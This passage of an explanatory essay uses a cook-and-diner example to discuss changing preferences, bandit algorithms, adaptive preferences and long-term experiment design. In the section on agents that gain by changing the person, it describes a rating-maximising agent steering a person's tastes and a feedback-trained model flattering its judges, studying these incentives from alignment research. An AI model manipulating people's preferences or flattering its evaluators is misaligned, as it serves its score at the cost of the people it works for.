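| Level 3 came to please | 7 | 8 | Level 3 |
| "7" came to mean a better dinner | 5 | 3 | Level 2 |

A cook that serves only level 2 sees that level's rating fall from 7 to 5 in both the first row and the last, but raising the heat would be right in only one of those cases. Letting the diner choose between levels 2 and 3 on the same evening removes the effect of scale drift, because she judges both by the same standard. Her choice doesn't show whether she came to like level 2 less or level 3 more, which matters because if level 2 became dull to her, level 3 may too.

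Scale drift can affect many people at once. Yehuda Koren reported in 2009 that the average Netflix rating had jumped by about a fifth of a star in early 2004, and he suspected that changes to the website were the cause. A program that treated ratings as a direct measure of enjoyment would have recorded a sudden increase in how much people enjoyed films.

### How people come to like chilli

Hardly anyone likes chilli at first. Capsaicin, the compound that makes it hot, activates the nerve endings that detect painful heat. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, interviewed, observed and tested people in Mexico and the United States to find out how they come to like it. They concluded that eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chilli seems to be enough. Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022), in *Chili pepper preference development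 and its impact on dietary intake*, report that the study had 395 participants and that, among Mexicans aged 5 to 16, the older ones tolerated more chilli (correlation 0.41). That fits a tolerance built up over years of meals, although children change in many other ways as they grow.

Regular chilli eaters feel the burn less than other people do. Siebert and colleagues review a study of 32 people in which chilli likers rated the burn of capsaicin at 5.8 on average and non-eaters rated it at 15.0. Exposure may have dulled the burn, or people who feel little burn to begin with may be the ones who take up chilli. A weaker burn doesn't fully explain the liking, because Rozin and Schiller found that likers still feel the irritation and enjoy the same sensation that puts other people off. They suggest possible reasons, including the company at meals, the way chilli livens up bland food, and the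 thrill of a danger that one knows to be harmless, as on a roller coaster. Exposure may not be enough without some such reason, since dogs and pigs in rural Mexico regularly eat leftovers full of chilli and don't come to prefer it.

Stevenson and Yeomans (1995) tested exposure more directly in *Does exposure enhance liking for the chilli burn?*, giving people a meal containing 2.5 or 5 parts per million of capsaicin once a week for five weeks. According to The Independent's *ivory towers*, the participants didn't normally eat chilli but had no strong feelings about it. Their liking for the burn rose steadily over the five meals at both strengths. Their ratings of the same food without chilli did not change significantly, so they were probably not just becoming more generous raters. Nor is a fading burn a good explanation, since a stronger burn tended to go with more liking (correlation 0.41).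 But Siebert and colleagues list only 12 participants, and the result may not apply to someone who hates chilli.

The cook also has to allow for changes that pass within a day. Several doses of capsaicin in quick succession can make each one feel hotter, but a pause of a few minutes afterward leaves the mouth less sensitive, sometimes for up to 24 hours. A woman who has curry for lunch may therefore find the leftovers mild at dinner without any lasting change in her tolerance. The increase in heat from repeated doses may hardly matter with real food. *Minimal sensitization to repeated capsaicin exposure during consumption of a real food* reports little increase when 75 adults ate ten identical samples of chicken tikka masala, one every 30 seconds.

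Not everyone can learn to love level 4. A Finnish study of 331 twins, also included in the review by Siebert and colleagues, found that genes accounted for 18 to 58 per cent of the differences in how much people liked pungent food.

### How far exposure goes

According to *Practice does make perfect. A longitudinal look at repeated taste exposure* (2008), earlier research had found that 10 to 15 tastings of a new food can increase liking and consumption. In the paper's own small clinical sample, children needed fewer tastings as they added more foods to their diet. Jane Wardle and colleagues published a larger trial in 2003, in which they randomly assigned 156 families to groups. In one group, parents offered their child a small taste of a disliked vegetable every day for 14 days. These children's liking and consumption of the vegetable rose more than those of children whose parents did nothing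 new.

Given these numbers, an efficient explorer may stop too early. The cook that dropped each level as soon as it could gave up on level 4 after about two servings, which saved the diner many bad dinners because the diner's tastes were fixed. If the diner were a child trying spinach, a cook following the same rule would record a dislike that another ten tastings might have removed.

The mere-exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc made famous in 1968, is the claim that people come to like what they encounter often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with pictures of made-up products in various proportions. Each additional viewing raised a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.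 A cook that announces "something unusual tonight" might weaken the effect in the same way.

Robert Bornstein pooled over 200 such experiments in 1989 and found a modest average effect, a correlation of about 0.26. Many of them used stimuli with no meaning for the participants, such as foreign characters, which show the effect clearly but are weaker evidence about food. In 2017, Matthew Montoya and colleagues analysed 268 curves of liking against number of exposures. On average, liking rose at first and then fell after many exposures. The fall looks like boredom, so serving a dish repeatedly to make it familiar can also make people tire of it.

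The best-known study of hedonic adaptation is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a control group. On a happiness scale from 0 to 5, the winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. Curmei and colleagues cite the study as showing that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness, but the difference between the accident victims and the controls is not negligible. The researchers measured everyone only once, so they could not observe anyone returning to a baseline. Richard Lucas later used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years, and found that those who became disabled grew less satisfied with life and largely stayed that way.

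Brickman's lottery winners also reported less pleasure from everyday things such as eating breakfast. Winning may have made them enjoy these things less, or they may have enjoyed them as much as before but rated them lower because their idea of great pleasure had changed.

Shorter studies also find declines, though these don't always last. Curmei and colleagues cite one study in which students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days, and another in which enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between 10 seconds and one minute into it. A drop within a minute could easily be boredom, and it can't show a lasting change in taste.

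### What happens when the agent's offers move the taste

Curmei and colleagues turned these effects into formulas and ran them on simulated users of a recommender system. In their formula for mere exposure, a person's taste moves a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards whatever she has just been given. Applied to her ideal heat $x_t$ and the level $v_t$ served on evening $t$, it reads

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\gamma\,(v_t-x_t).$$

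Suppose her ideal is level 1, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and the cook serves level 3 every night. After a week her ideal is 2.0, and after three weeks it is 2.8. If the cook had served level 1 instead, her ideal would still be 1. Either way, the cook ends up with evidence that it guessed her taste correctly. The same thing happened in the simulations, where a system that always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating settled on one item, and the user's taste converged to it.

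Curmei and colleagues' formula for hedonic adaptation pulls her taste back towards a fixed baseline whatever the cook serves. If the baseline is 1 and the pull is a tenth as strong as that of exposure, her taste settles at 2.8 instead of 3. In their formula for conditioning, taste moves towards an item that was better than she expected and away from one that was worse. Oddly, a pleasant item raised the user's expectations until a small disappointment made her taste decline, and eventually she liked hardly anything. They know of no psychological evidence for such swings, and take them as a possible sign that the formula is wrong. They tested none of the three formulas on data from real users.

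Their most useful result shows that measures of success can mislead. They built a recommender that keeps pushing a user's taste in the direction it has just moved by offering only items in that direction. It did worse than a standard method when tastes were fixed, but better on both average ratings and variety when tastes changed with exposure. A company might check those two measures for reassurance, but the variety came from steering the user through one taste after another.

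A person who picks from a menu can be steered as well. In the model that Agarwal and Brown use, each option's score depends on its share of her past choices, with recent choices counting more. She picks each option on the menu with probability proportional to its score. Suppose the score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the option's share, and she has eaten all five heat levels equally often. Every evening the cook offers level 3 and one of the other four levels in turn. At first she picks level 3 half the time. This raises its share and therefore its score, so she picks it more often, and in the long run she picks it at 87 per cent of dinners. The cook could have done the same with any other level.

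She made every one of those choices herself, and a record of them would look like a strong preference for level 3. Agarwal and Brown prove that when scores rise with familiarity in roughly this way, a recommender can learn to steer people towards nearly any mix of options, even if it doesn't know the scoring formula at the start. For less regular tastes, they limit the goal to mixes that the recommender can produce whatever the person has chosen before. But the regret in their theorems is based on the recommender's reward, which can be anything that depends on what she picks, including advertising revenue, and may have little to do with how well she eats.

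### The cost of following a moving taste

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the cook, such as a pregnancy or a new job in Chengdu. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) worked out how much reward an agent loses when it has to keep up with such changes.

As her tastes change, old ratings become misleading. Suppose her enjoyment of level 2 falls by 0.02 points per dinner, and her ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 2, as before. The cook estimates her present enjoyment by averaging her latest ratings.

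| Ratings averaged | Typical error from noise | Error from outdated ratings | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 27 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

If the taste were fixed, 100 ratings would bring the typical error down to 0.2 points. Because the taste changes here, the cook is still off by a full point after 100 ratings, and it does best to forget ratings from more than about 27 dinners ago. Besbes and colleagues call this the tension between remembering and forgetting. A cook that forgets has fewer ratings to use, so it has to explore more.

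To measure how much tastes change, they take the largest change in any option's average from one evening to the next, and add these up over the whole job. The sum $V$ can come from a slow drift or from a few sudden jumps. With $K$ options and $T$ dinners, no method can keep its worst-case regret below the order of

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

and their own method comes close to this. Regret here compares the cook with one that always knows tonight's best level.

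The formula comes from repeating the worst case for fixed tastes, in which the job ends just as the cook is about to find the favourite. Every $\Delta$ dinners, a new level chosen at random becomes her favourite, by a gap $\epsilon$ of about $\sqrt{K/\Delta}$. The cook therefore loses about $\epsilon$ at most of the dinners, or about $\epsilon T$ in total. There are $T/\Delta$ changes of size $\epsilon$, so $V=\epsilon T/\Delta$. Combining the two equations gives $\Delta=K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and then $\epsilon T=(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

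If her taste changes by a fixed total amount, the loss per dinner shrinks as the job gets longer. But if her taste keeps changing at the same pace, $V$ grows with $T$ and regret becomes proportional to $T$. The cook then loses about as much per dinner in its tenth year as in its first, despite the extra data.

Practical methods differ mainly in how they reduce the influence of old ratings. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, adapted upper confidence bounds in three ways: restarting at regular intervals, using only a window of recent ratings, and giving older ratings less weight. All three achieve the best possible order of regret.

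Exploration can't end because the cook learns nothing about levels it doesn't serve. Even perfectly consistent ratings wouldn't help with this. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that low noise makes it cheaper to estimate an option's value but doesn't remove the need to monitor options that may have improved unobserved. Suppose one dinner at level 3 tells the cook exactly how much she likes it, and loses 2 points while level 2 is still her favourite. About once in 200 dinners, level 3 becomes better by a point without any outward sign. If the cook tries level 3 every $m$ dinners, it loses on average

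$$\frac{2}{m}+\frac{m}{400}$$

points per dinner, where the second term is the cost of noticing the change late. The best interval is about 28 dinners. Checking and late discovery then lose her roughly 52 points a year, and they do so every year. A cook that stopped checking would lose a point at every dinner after the change.

How often the cook should check depends on how much her tastes change, which the cook may not know. Checking rarely works well if her tastes are steady, but badly if they change a lot. Zhang proves that no single policy can match, for every amount of change, a policy designed for that amount, and that the penalty is at least of order $(T/K)^{1/4}$ in the worst case.

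All these results assume that her tastes change in the same way whatever the cook serves. If level 3 became her favourite because she had been eating it, "tonight's best level" depends on the cook's earlier menus. Low regret then shows only that the cook served what she had come to like.

### The earlier taste or the later one

Suppose a diner liked spice level 2 best at the start of the year, but likes level 3 best after a year of gradually hotter food. Her current preference is a reason for the cook to serve level 3, since she is the one eating it. But relying on that preference alone would justify anything that people can be brought to accept.

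The philosopher Jon Elster examined a version of this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available without the person noticing. He was criticizing the idea that a society does well if it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, a society could do well by taking options away until people stopped wanting them.

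Elster did not object to every change of taste. Someone may deliberately train herself to enjoy what she can have, which he called character planning, or she may try two things and learn which is better. He distinguished learning from sour grapes by what happens when the missing option comes back. Suppose the cook has no hot chillies and says that she never cared for hot food. If she wants level 3 as soon as the shop restocks it, her indifference was sour grapes, but if she has eaten both levels and still picks level 2, she has learned something about her taste.

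By this standard, a liking for level 3 looks trustworthy if it developed while level 2 was always on offer. If the cook served only level 3 for a year, her liking is more suspect, and the cook can check it by bringing level 2 back. But this check can mislead, because after a year at level 3, level 2 may taste of nothing, so she would turn it down even if she would have been just as happy staying at level 2 all along.

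Critics think Elster condemned too much. Martha Nussbaum pointed out that a child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to what is possible and is better off for it. In her view, adaptation is a problem when people stop wanting things everyone is entitled to, such as education or safety. That helps with serious deprivation, but a list of entitlements can't be used to decide how hot a curry should be. Donald Bruckner (2009), defending adaptive preferences, proposed that a person's own appraisal should decide. If a diner reflects on how she came to like level 3 and is content with it, the taste is worth satisfying. This suits the cook's problem better, provided the diner knows what the cook did. If she believes her taste simply matured, she can't appraise a year of planned increases. Even if she is well informed, her appraisal may have adapted along with her taste.

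### An agent that gains by changing the person

No one stood to gain when Elster's fox changed its opinion of the grapes, but an agent trained on a person's responses can score better if her tastes change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this possibility by letting the reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the person values it, change over time and respond to what the agent does.

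Suppose the cook can make only levels 2 and 4, and that after ten dinners at level 4 her taste changes for good.

| | Rating of level 2 | Rating of level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | 7 | 2 |
| Her taste after ten dinners at level 4 | 5 | 9 |

Over 100 dinners, serving level 2 earns the cook 700 points. Serving level 4 earns 830, with 20 from the first ten miserable dinners and 810 from the rest. A cook that maximises her ratings will therefore make her miserable first, as long as the job lasts for more than 35 dinners. If the cook learns by trial and error which menus earn the most points over a long job, it can find this plan without anyone programming or intending it, because her changing taste affects the score. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible tastes who cannot return to the first after changing to the second. If the average reward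 after the change is higher than any the agent could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal plan influences the person.

Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Misleading headlines get clicks now but lose readers' trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the immediate response keeps recommending them. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

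The alternative is to change which taste is used for scoring. They compare eight ways of doing this. The third column applies each to the cook example, assuming that her taste would stay the same without a cook.

| Criterion | Which taste scores each dinner | What the cook serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste that evening | Level 4 | Rewards changing her taste |
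| Final reward | Her taste at the end of the job | Level 4 | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Her taste on the first evening | Level 2 | Can stop her from ever changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without the agent | Level 2 | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Her taste that evening, but the agent may not alter how it develops | Level 2 | May forbid almost everything |
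| Myopic reward | Her taste tonight, ignoring all later dinners | Level 2 | Overlooks later harm |
| Privileged reward | One taste that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the taste chosen | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could have | Mostly level 2 | May allow only leaving her alone |

Final reward is the most permissive criterion. In the example, it favours changing her taste even in a job of ten dinners, because all ten are scored by her new taste. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this criterion, because people compare answers after reading them. A model can then score better by winning over the person who judges its answers, for instance with flattery.

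An agent that maximizes initial reward can still have a reason to influence a person's tastes, even though it never consults the changed tastes. Suppose she already loves level 4 when the cook starts, and later begins to go off it. A cook that serves her initial taste would keep serving level 4, and would make her love it again if it could. Serving an initial taste can also turn a person against it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet, and then keeps him one against his later wishes.

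Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows the agent to follow only plans that are at least as good, by every taste she could have, as having no agent. Among those plans, it picks one that can't be made better by one taste without becoming worse by another. Suppose she would cook level 1 on her own, which scores 6 by her original taste and 4 by her new one. The cook may then serve level 4 at up to one dinner in five. Twenty such dinners out of 100 would be enough to change her taste, but the whole menu would be at least as good as her own cooking by both tastes. If her own cooking were better, say 6.5 by the original taste and 7.5 by the new one, no mix of levels 2 and 4 would be at least as good by both, and the cook would have to leave her to cook for herself.

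The example may seem rigged, since few people would come to love a dinner they had rated a 2. Carroll and colleagues accept that their own examples are simple, and say they are meant only to prove that each criterion can fail. They don't show how often real systems change people's tastes, but they cite flattering chatbots and clickbait as evidence that some undesirable influence already occurs. The basic question of which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should optimise was still open in December 2025, when Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) raised it again in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at a leading machine-learning conference.

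Forbidding all influence is also unattractive, because people sometimes want their tastes changed. A woman about to marry into a family that eats everything at level 4 might ask the cook to get her used to it. She is judging the change itself, but all eight criteria score only the dinners. Carroll and colleagues regard the lack of such judgements as a limitation of their model. Her request gives the cook a reason to serve dinners she dislikes for a while, but it still has to decide what to do if she asks it to stop after the fourth dinner.

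## Trial schedules that separate taste from boredom and adaptation

Suppose the cook serves the level 2 curry five nights running, and the diner rates it 8, 6, 5, 5 and 4. The cook should serve it less often if she is bored with it, drop it if she has learned to dislike it because it gives her heartburn, make it hotter if she has adapted to the heat, and stop asking for ratings if she is tired of giving them.

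More nights of the same curry can't show which it is. By night $n$ she has eaten $n$ curries and answered $n$ questions. If each curry lowers her rating by $\beta_1$ and each question lowers it by $\beta_2$, her rating on night $n$ is

$$b-\beta_1 n-\beta_2 n=b-(\beta_1+\beta_2)\,n.$$

The ratings measure only the sum of the two effects, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Learned dislike and adaptation also grow with the same count, so including them in the formula adds more terms in $n$ that the ratings can't separate. The shape of the curve doesn't help much either. In Liu and colleagues' boredom model, enjoyment drops steeply and then levels off, but a person who stops answering carefully could produce the same curve.

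### Three diagnostic trials

The cook has to change something other than the number of curries. The table shows what each cause predicts for three such trials.

| Cause of the fall | Level 2 curry after a long break | Plain noodles tonight | Level 3 curry tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Back to about 8 | As high as usual | Low, because boredom spreads to similar dishes |
| Learned dislike | Still low | As high as usual | Low, and lower still if the heat is the problem |
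| Adaptation to the heat | Still low | As high as usual | Higher than it used to be |
| Tiredness with being asked | Low if the questions continued during the break, recovered if they stopped | Low | Low |

None of these three trials can identify all four causes alone, but together they give a different pattern of results for each cause. The noodles only show whether she is tired of being asked. The break separates boredom from learned dislike and adaptation, as long as the cook keeps asking for ratings in the meantime. Level 3 identifies adaptation.

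Different causes can still produce the same ratings. If she is bored, she might rate level 3 higher just because it is slightly different. The cook can check this by also serving level 1, which would benefit from novelty but not from adaptation to heat. It is harder to rule out that she always preferred more heat and only found out during the week, because she would then rate level 2 low and level 3 high after the break, just as if she had adapted. To distinguish these two explanations, the cook needs ratings of level 3 from before the run of curries. Causes can also combine, so the break might reverse only half of the drop in ratings.

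Animal researchers use a version of the noodle trial. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that could turn on a light at the front of their chamber, and did so less and less over half an hour. When the same response turned on a light at the back instead, they responded more than at baseline. Exhaustion alone can't explain the decline, because exhausted rats would not have responded more when the light moved.

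The result of the break is harder to interpret. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* reports that a response weakened by repetition recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops, but that some of the weakening can last for days or weeks. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* reports that recovery is much slower after a very large number of exposures. So if the curry gets a 5 after a week's rest, the cook should try a longer break before concluding that she dislikes it.

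There is good evidence that people tire of questions. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that prompt people several times a day to report how they feel. Among 706 adults who answered up to 42 prompts in a week, response time fell by 32 per cent. Practice could explain that, but in another study the share of answers given too fast to be careful rose from 3 to 8 per cent over a week. People in a third study said they coped with the burden by answering quickly, and their answers became more neutral. A diner whose answers became more neutral would rate a good curry lower and a bad one higher.

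First answers can also be too high. Stone and colleagues cite several studies in which people reported stronger feelings at the start for no apparent reason, though *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no such effect. Repeated asking can also raise ratings. In *Anchoring biases affect repeated scores of thermal, moisture, tactile and comfort sensations*, people who reported their discomfort every five minutes during exercise gave higher scores than people who reported it once. The cook can't assume that ratings would have stayed constant without boredom, so it should compare the curry with other dishes that she rated equally often.

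### Designs that supply the trials

**Interleaving** means mixing other dishes in among the curries. If the cook chooses at random which nights to serve curry and which nights to ask for a rating, the number of curries and the number of questions no longer rise together, and the cook can estimate their effects separately. But interleaving also reduces the boredom the cook is trying to measure. With the earlier values for the curry, her enjoyment falls by 4 points in the long run if she eats it every night, but by only 1.3 if she eats it every second night. Detecting a fall about a third as large takes about nine times as many ratings. Long runs of curry are therefore better for measuring boredom, although interleaving is better for comparing dishes.

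**Counterbalancing** arranges the order so that no dish always comes later than another. Suppose all her ratings fall by half a point a night because she is tired of being asked. If the cook alternates levels 2, 3, 2, 3, level 3 comes one night later on average, so it looks half a point worse relative to level 2 than it is. The order 2, 3, 3, 2 removes this error because both levels have the same average position. The correction is exact only if her ratings fall steadily. If they drop by 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 points on the four nights, level 3 still looks 0.75 points worse. The cook can cancel that error by later running the reverse order, 3, 2, 2, 3, if her ratings fall the same way again.

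A **washout** is a break between treatments that lets the effects of one wear off before the next begins. For the cook, this means nights without curry. If half of her boredom disappears each night, then after five nights of curry, a week of other food brings her within 0.03 points of being fresh. If only a tenth disappears each night, almost half of the boredom remains after a week, and the cook could mistake it for a lasting dislike.

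Doctors combine these methods in crossover trials on a single patient, called N-of-1 trials. The patient takes two or more treatments several times each, in random order. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* (Schmid and Yang, 2022) describes one series in which 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease followed two diets for two eight-week periods each. When a washout would be unsafe or take too long, researchers sometimes ignore the first measurements after each switch instead. This requires an untestable assumption about how long the old treatment keeps working. A single patient switches only a few times, so the trial gives little information about these leftover effects. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* advises against correcting for them statistically and recommends a long enough washout.

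Schmid and Yang list the requirements for such trials, which include a stable condition, treatments that act quickly and wear off quickly, and a return to the starting point after each period. Boredom meets these requirements reasonably well, but adaptation doesn't, because it lasts. Once a year of level 3 has changed the diner's taste, the cook can't restore the taste she had before she ever ate it.

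To measure lasting changes, researchers need a **holdout**, a random group of people who don't get the treatment. A sauce company could keep some subscribers on mild sauce for a year while the rest switched to hotter sauce, then give everyone the same samples. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used a holdout at Facebook in a nine-year experiment. A cook with only one diner can't use this method because there is no one else to form a comparison group.

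### How Google measured ad blindness

Google's advertising team faced the same problem as the cook, but with a very large number of people. Showing more adverts above search results brings more clicks immediately, but users may gradually learn to ignore adverts, which Google calls ads blindness. They can also become more willing to click, which it calls sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team measured both effects.

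An ordinary A/B test couldn't isolate the effect of what users had learned, even when the team ran it for months. Suppose group A sees the usual adverts and group B sees more. The difference in clicks combines the direct effect of more adverts with the effect of what users have learned. The direct effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the season and with every other change to the search engine. Even a small shift can hide the learning, and the team found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

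To solve this, they added a period after the treatment in which both groups saw identical adverts. The direct effect is then gone, so any remaining difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw before. They also compared the groups before the treatment to check that both started out alike.

The drawback is that the result arrives only when the treatment is over, often after several months. To follow the learning as it happened, the team added another group. Each day, they drew a new random sample of browsers that normally received the usual adverts, and gave them treatment B for that day only. On any given day, this sample and the long-term group saw the same adverts, and differed only in what they had seen earlier. Because Google identified browsers by cookies, small files that a website stores on them, the team called this the cookie-day method. If $T_0^t$ is the average response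 on day $t$ of users who have had the treatment since day 0, and $T_t^t$ is that of users who got it for the first time on day $t$, the learning is

$$\delta(t)=T_0^t-T_t^t.$$

A sauce company could do the same by serving level 3 to people who have eaten it for three months and to people who usually eat level 1. If the first group rates it 7 and the second rates it 4, the three months of exposure account for the 3-point difference.

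In their 2015 conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues report on ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. After each change, users' willingness to click moved along a roughly exponential curve and settled at a new level. The speed was about the same for all ten. They attribute these shifts to the relevance of the adverts that users had already seen or clicked, and to the quality of the pages those adverts led to. This suggests that users were learning what to expect, because boredom alone would not explain why good adverts made them click more.

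Google acted on the results by changing its advertising auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click and, over two years, cutting the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half. The team reports that this was good for both users and the business. These are a company's claims about its own product, and clicks on adverts don't measure how much people value a search engine.

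Despite Google's size, the team also had only what it called "extremely small data" for predicting the effects of later changes, because most of the studies took about three months and each supplied one data point. Browsers that keep their cookies for months may belong to unusual people, although the team thought it unlikely that such a bias would follow the quality of the adverts so closely. Because the method measures groups, it can't show whether everyone became slightly blinder to adverts or a few people stopped looking at them altogether.

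*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the information in the same kind of data. Users join an experiment on different days, so several comparisons can measure the effect of three days' exposure. On day 3, researchers can compare users who joined on day 0 with those who have just joined, and on day 4 they can compare users who joined on day 1 with that day's newcomers. Averaging these comparisons, with more weight on the more precise ones, made the confidence intervals half as wide as with the cookie-day method, but the estimate of the long-term effect itself improved only slightly.

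A simulation based on the clicks of 41,768 real users shows how departures can hide harm. The simulated treatment raised clicks at first but drove people away. Its immediate effect was +0.32, and its long-term effect among those who stayed was nearly zero, at +0.02. The total effect, including the clicks lost from people who had left, was −0.70.

### Novelty effects

When a website changes, users may react to the change itself, and part of the effect then fades. Experimenters call this a novelty effect. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities to discuss how well short tests predict long-term results. Most agreed that the size of an effect commonly changes after the first few days but its direction seldom does. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would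 have matched the decision after two months.

Two months may still be too short. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. In the paper's table of individual cases, the effect of Pinterest's badges shrank but stayed positive, while the other three effects changed direction.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
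|---|---|---|
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users up 7% | Still up, but by 2.5% |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals in its ranking | Activity up after a month | Activity down after two years |

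The Pinterest result looks like novelty wearing off. In the other three cases, users probably needed time to learn that the service had become better or worse, as they did with Google's adverts. An early result can therefore be too favourable or too unfavourable, depending on which process is occurring.

A fading effect can also level off for a while before it disappears. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions (2026)* reports an experiment in which some users of an app could see a reminder video during one week. They used the app 12.8 per cent more than the control group at first, then 5 to 6 per cent more for the next six weekly measurements, before the difference stopped being statistically significant. Anyone who stopped measuring in the fifth week would have thought the remaining effect was permanent. These users' night-time use was still 22 per cent higher in the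 last week measured.

The usual remedy is to discard the first days of data, known as the burn-in period. *When Both Sides Adapt (2026)* points out that a user who found an old language model bad at some task may have stopped asking for it, so she won't notice an improvement until she tries again. Discarding the early data gives more weight to users who have adapted to the new model, which is right for predicting its eventual value but not for measuring what the change does for people now. Similarly, if a diner gave up on the cook's fish after one bad evening, her orders won't show that the cook has since improved the recipe.

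### What the trials cost

A platform can spread these comparisons over millions of people, but the cook must make them all with one diner. With rating noise of 2 points, detecting a one-point recovery by two standard errors takes 32 servings in each condition, the same number as for a one-point gap between heat levels. Suppose the cook serves curry for five nights, then other food for a week, and repeats. Each 12-night cycle gives one rating when she is fresh and one when she is bored. Thirty-two cycles take 384 nights, which few people would agree to, and her taste may change in that time.

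Large effects take far fewer cycles to detect. If the break brings her true rating from 4 back to 8, two cycles are enough. The cook can also act on weaker evidence, such as a rating of 8 for the curry after a single break. That rating is 7.4 times as likely if her true rating has recovered to 8 as it is if her true rating has stayed at 4.

The cook may not need to know the cause right away. Serving other food for two weeks is a sensible response to boredom, and it does little harm if she has adapted or learned to dislike the curry. It also provides the break from curry and the different dish that the cook needs to tell these explanations apart. The cause matters only when the cook must decide whether to bring the curry back, and at what heat.

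### Pooling across people

A cook with many diners can ask each of them for fewer trials. Suppose nine people each go through four cycles. One person's average recovery has a standard error of 1.4 points, too large to detect a one-point recovery. But if people's true recoveries vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over all nine has a standard error of 0.5. A one-point average recovery would then be two standard errors above zero, which meets the usual standard.

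A hierarchical model uses the group to improve the estimate for each person. It treats each true recovery as a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If a person's own data show a recovery of $y$ with standard error $s$, and the model knows $\mu$ and $\tau$, its estimate for her is

$$w\,y+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

Suppose people recover by 1 point on average and her own data show 4 points. With $\tau=0.5$, the model gives her data a weight of 11 per cent and estimates 1.3 points, attributing most of her difference from the average to chance. With $\tau=2$, the weight is 67 per cent and the estimate is 3 points. The estimate depends heavily on $\tau$, and Schmid and Yang warn that such measures of variation are hard to estimate from a few trials.

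The model also assumes that everyone belongs to the same bell curve. In the comics experiment by Leqi and colleagues, readers on average slightly preferred the series in rotation, but daily readers preferred them in blocks. A model with a single curve would pull its estimates for both groups towards a mild liking for variety, which describes neither group, and a service that relied on it would give daily readers the order they liked less.

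Giving each group its own mean would solve this if the cook knew which groups matter. But each mean would then come from fewer people, and the daily readers' result may already have been due to chance. Each reader saw the comics in only one order, so the experiment couldn't measure individual reactions, which a crossover trial could have done. In the bowel disease trial, Schmid and Yang found that certain diets reduced pain on average but helped only some of the children. The children who withdrew tended to be those the diets weren't helping, so leaving them out of the analysis would have made the diets look better.

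### Asking her why

It would be quicker to ask the diner why her rating fell. She may know of a cause that no schedule of dinners would reveal, such as a new medicine. If she says the curry gives her heartburn, the cook should stop serving it rather than test whether she is right.

Her answer is weaker evidence about the other causes, because she has to remember how the curry tasted a week ago, and people's memory of their own ratings is unreliable. In the comics experiment, the least satisfied readers were also the worst at recalling their earlier ratings, so memory may be poorest in the people whose low ratings need explaining. People also predict their own boredom badly, and asking about boredom can increase it, so "What did you think of it tonight?" is a safer question than "Are you tired of curry?"

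The cook can start from her answer and then test it. Suppose the four causes seem equally likely at first, and she names the right one 60 per cent of the time. If she says she is bored, the probability of boredom rises from 25 to 60 per cent. The cook then serves no curry for two weeks, still asking for a rating every night, and she rates the next curry 8. That rating raises the probability to 92 per cent. Without her answer, the same rating would have raised it only to 71 per cent.

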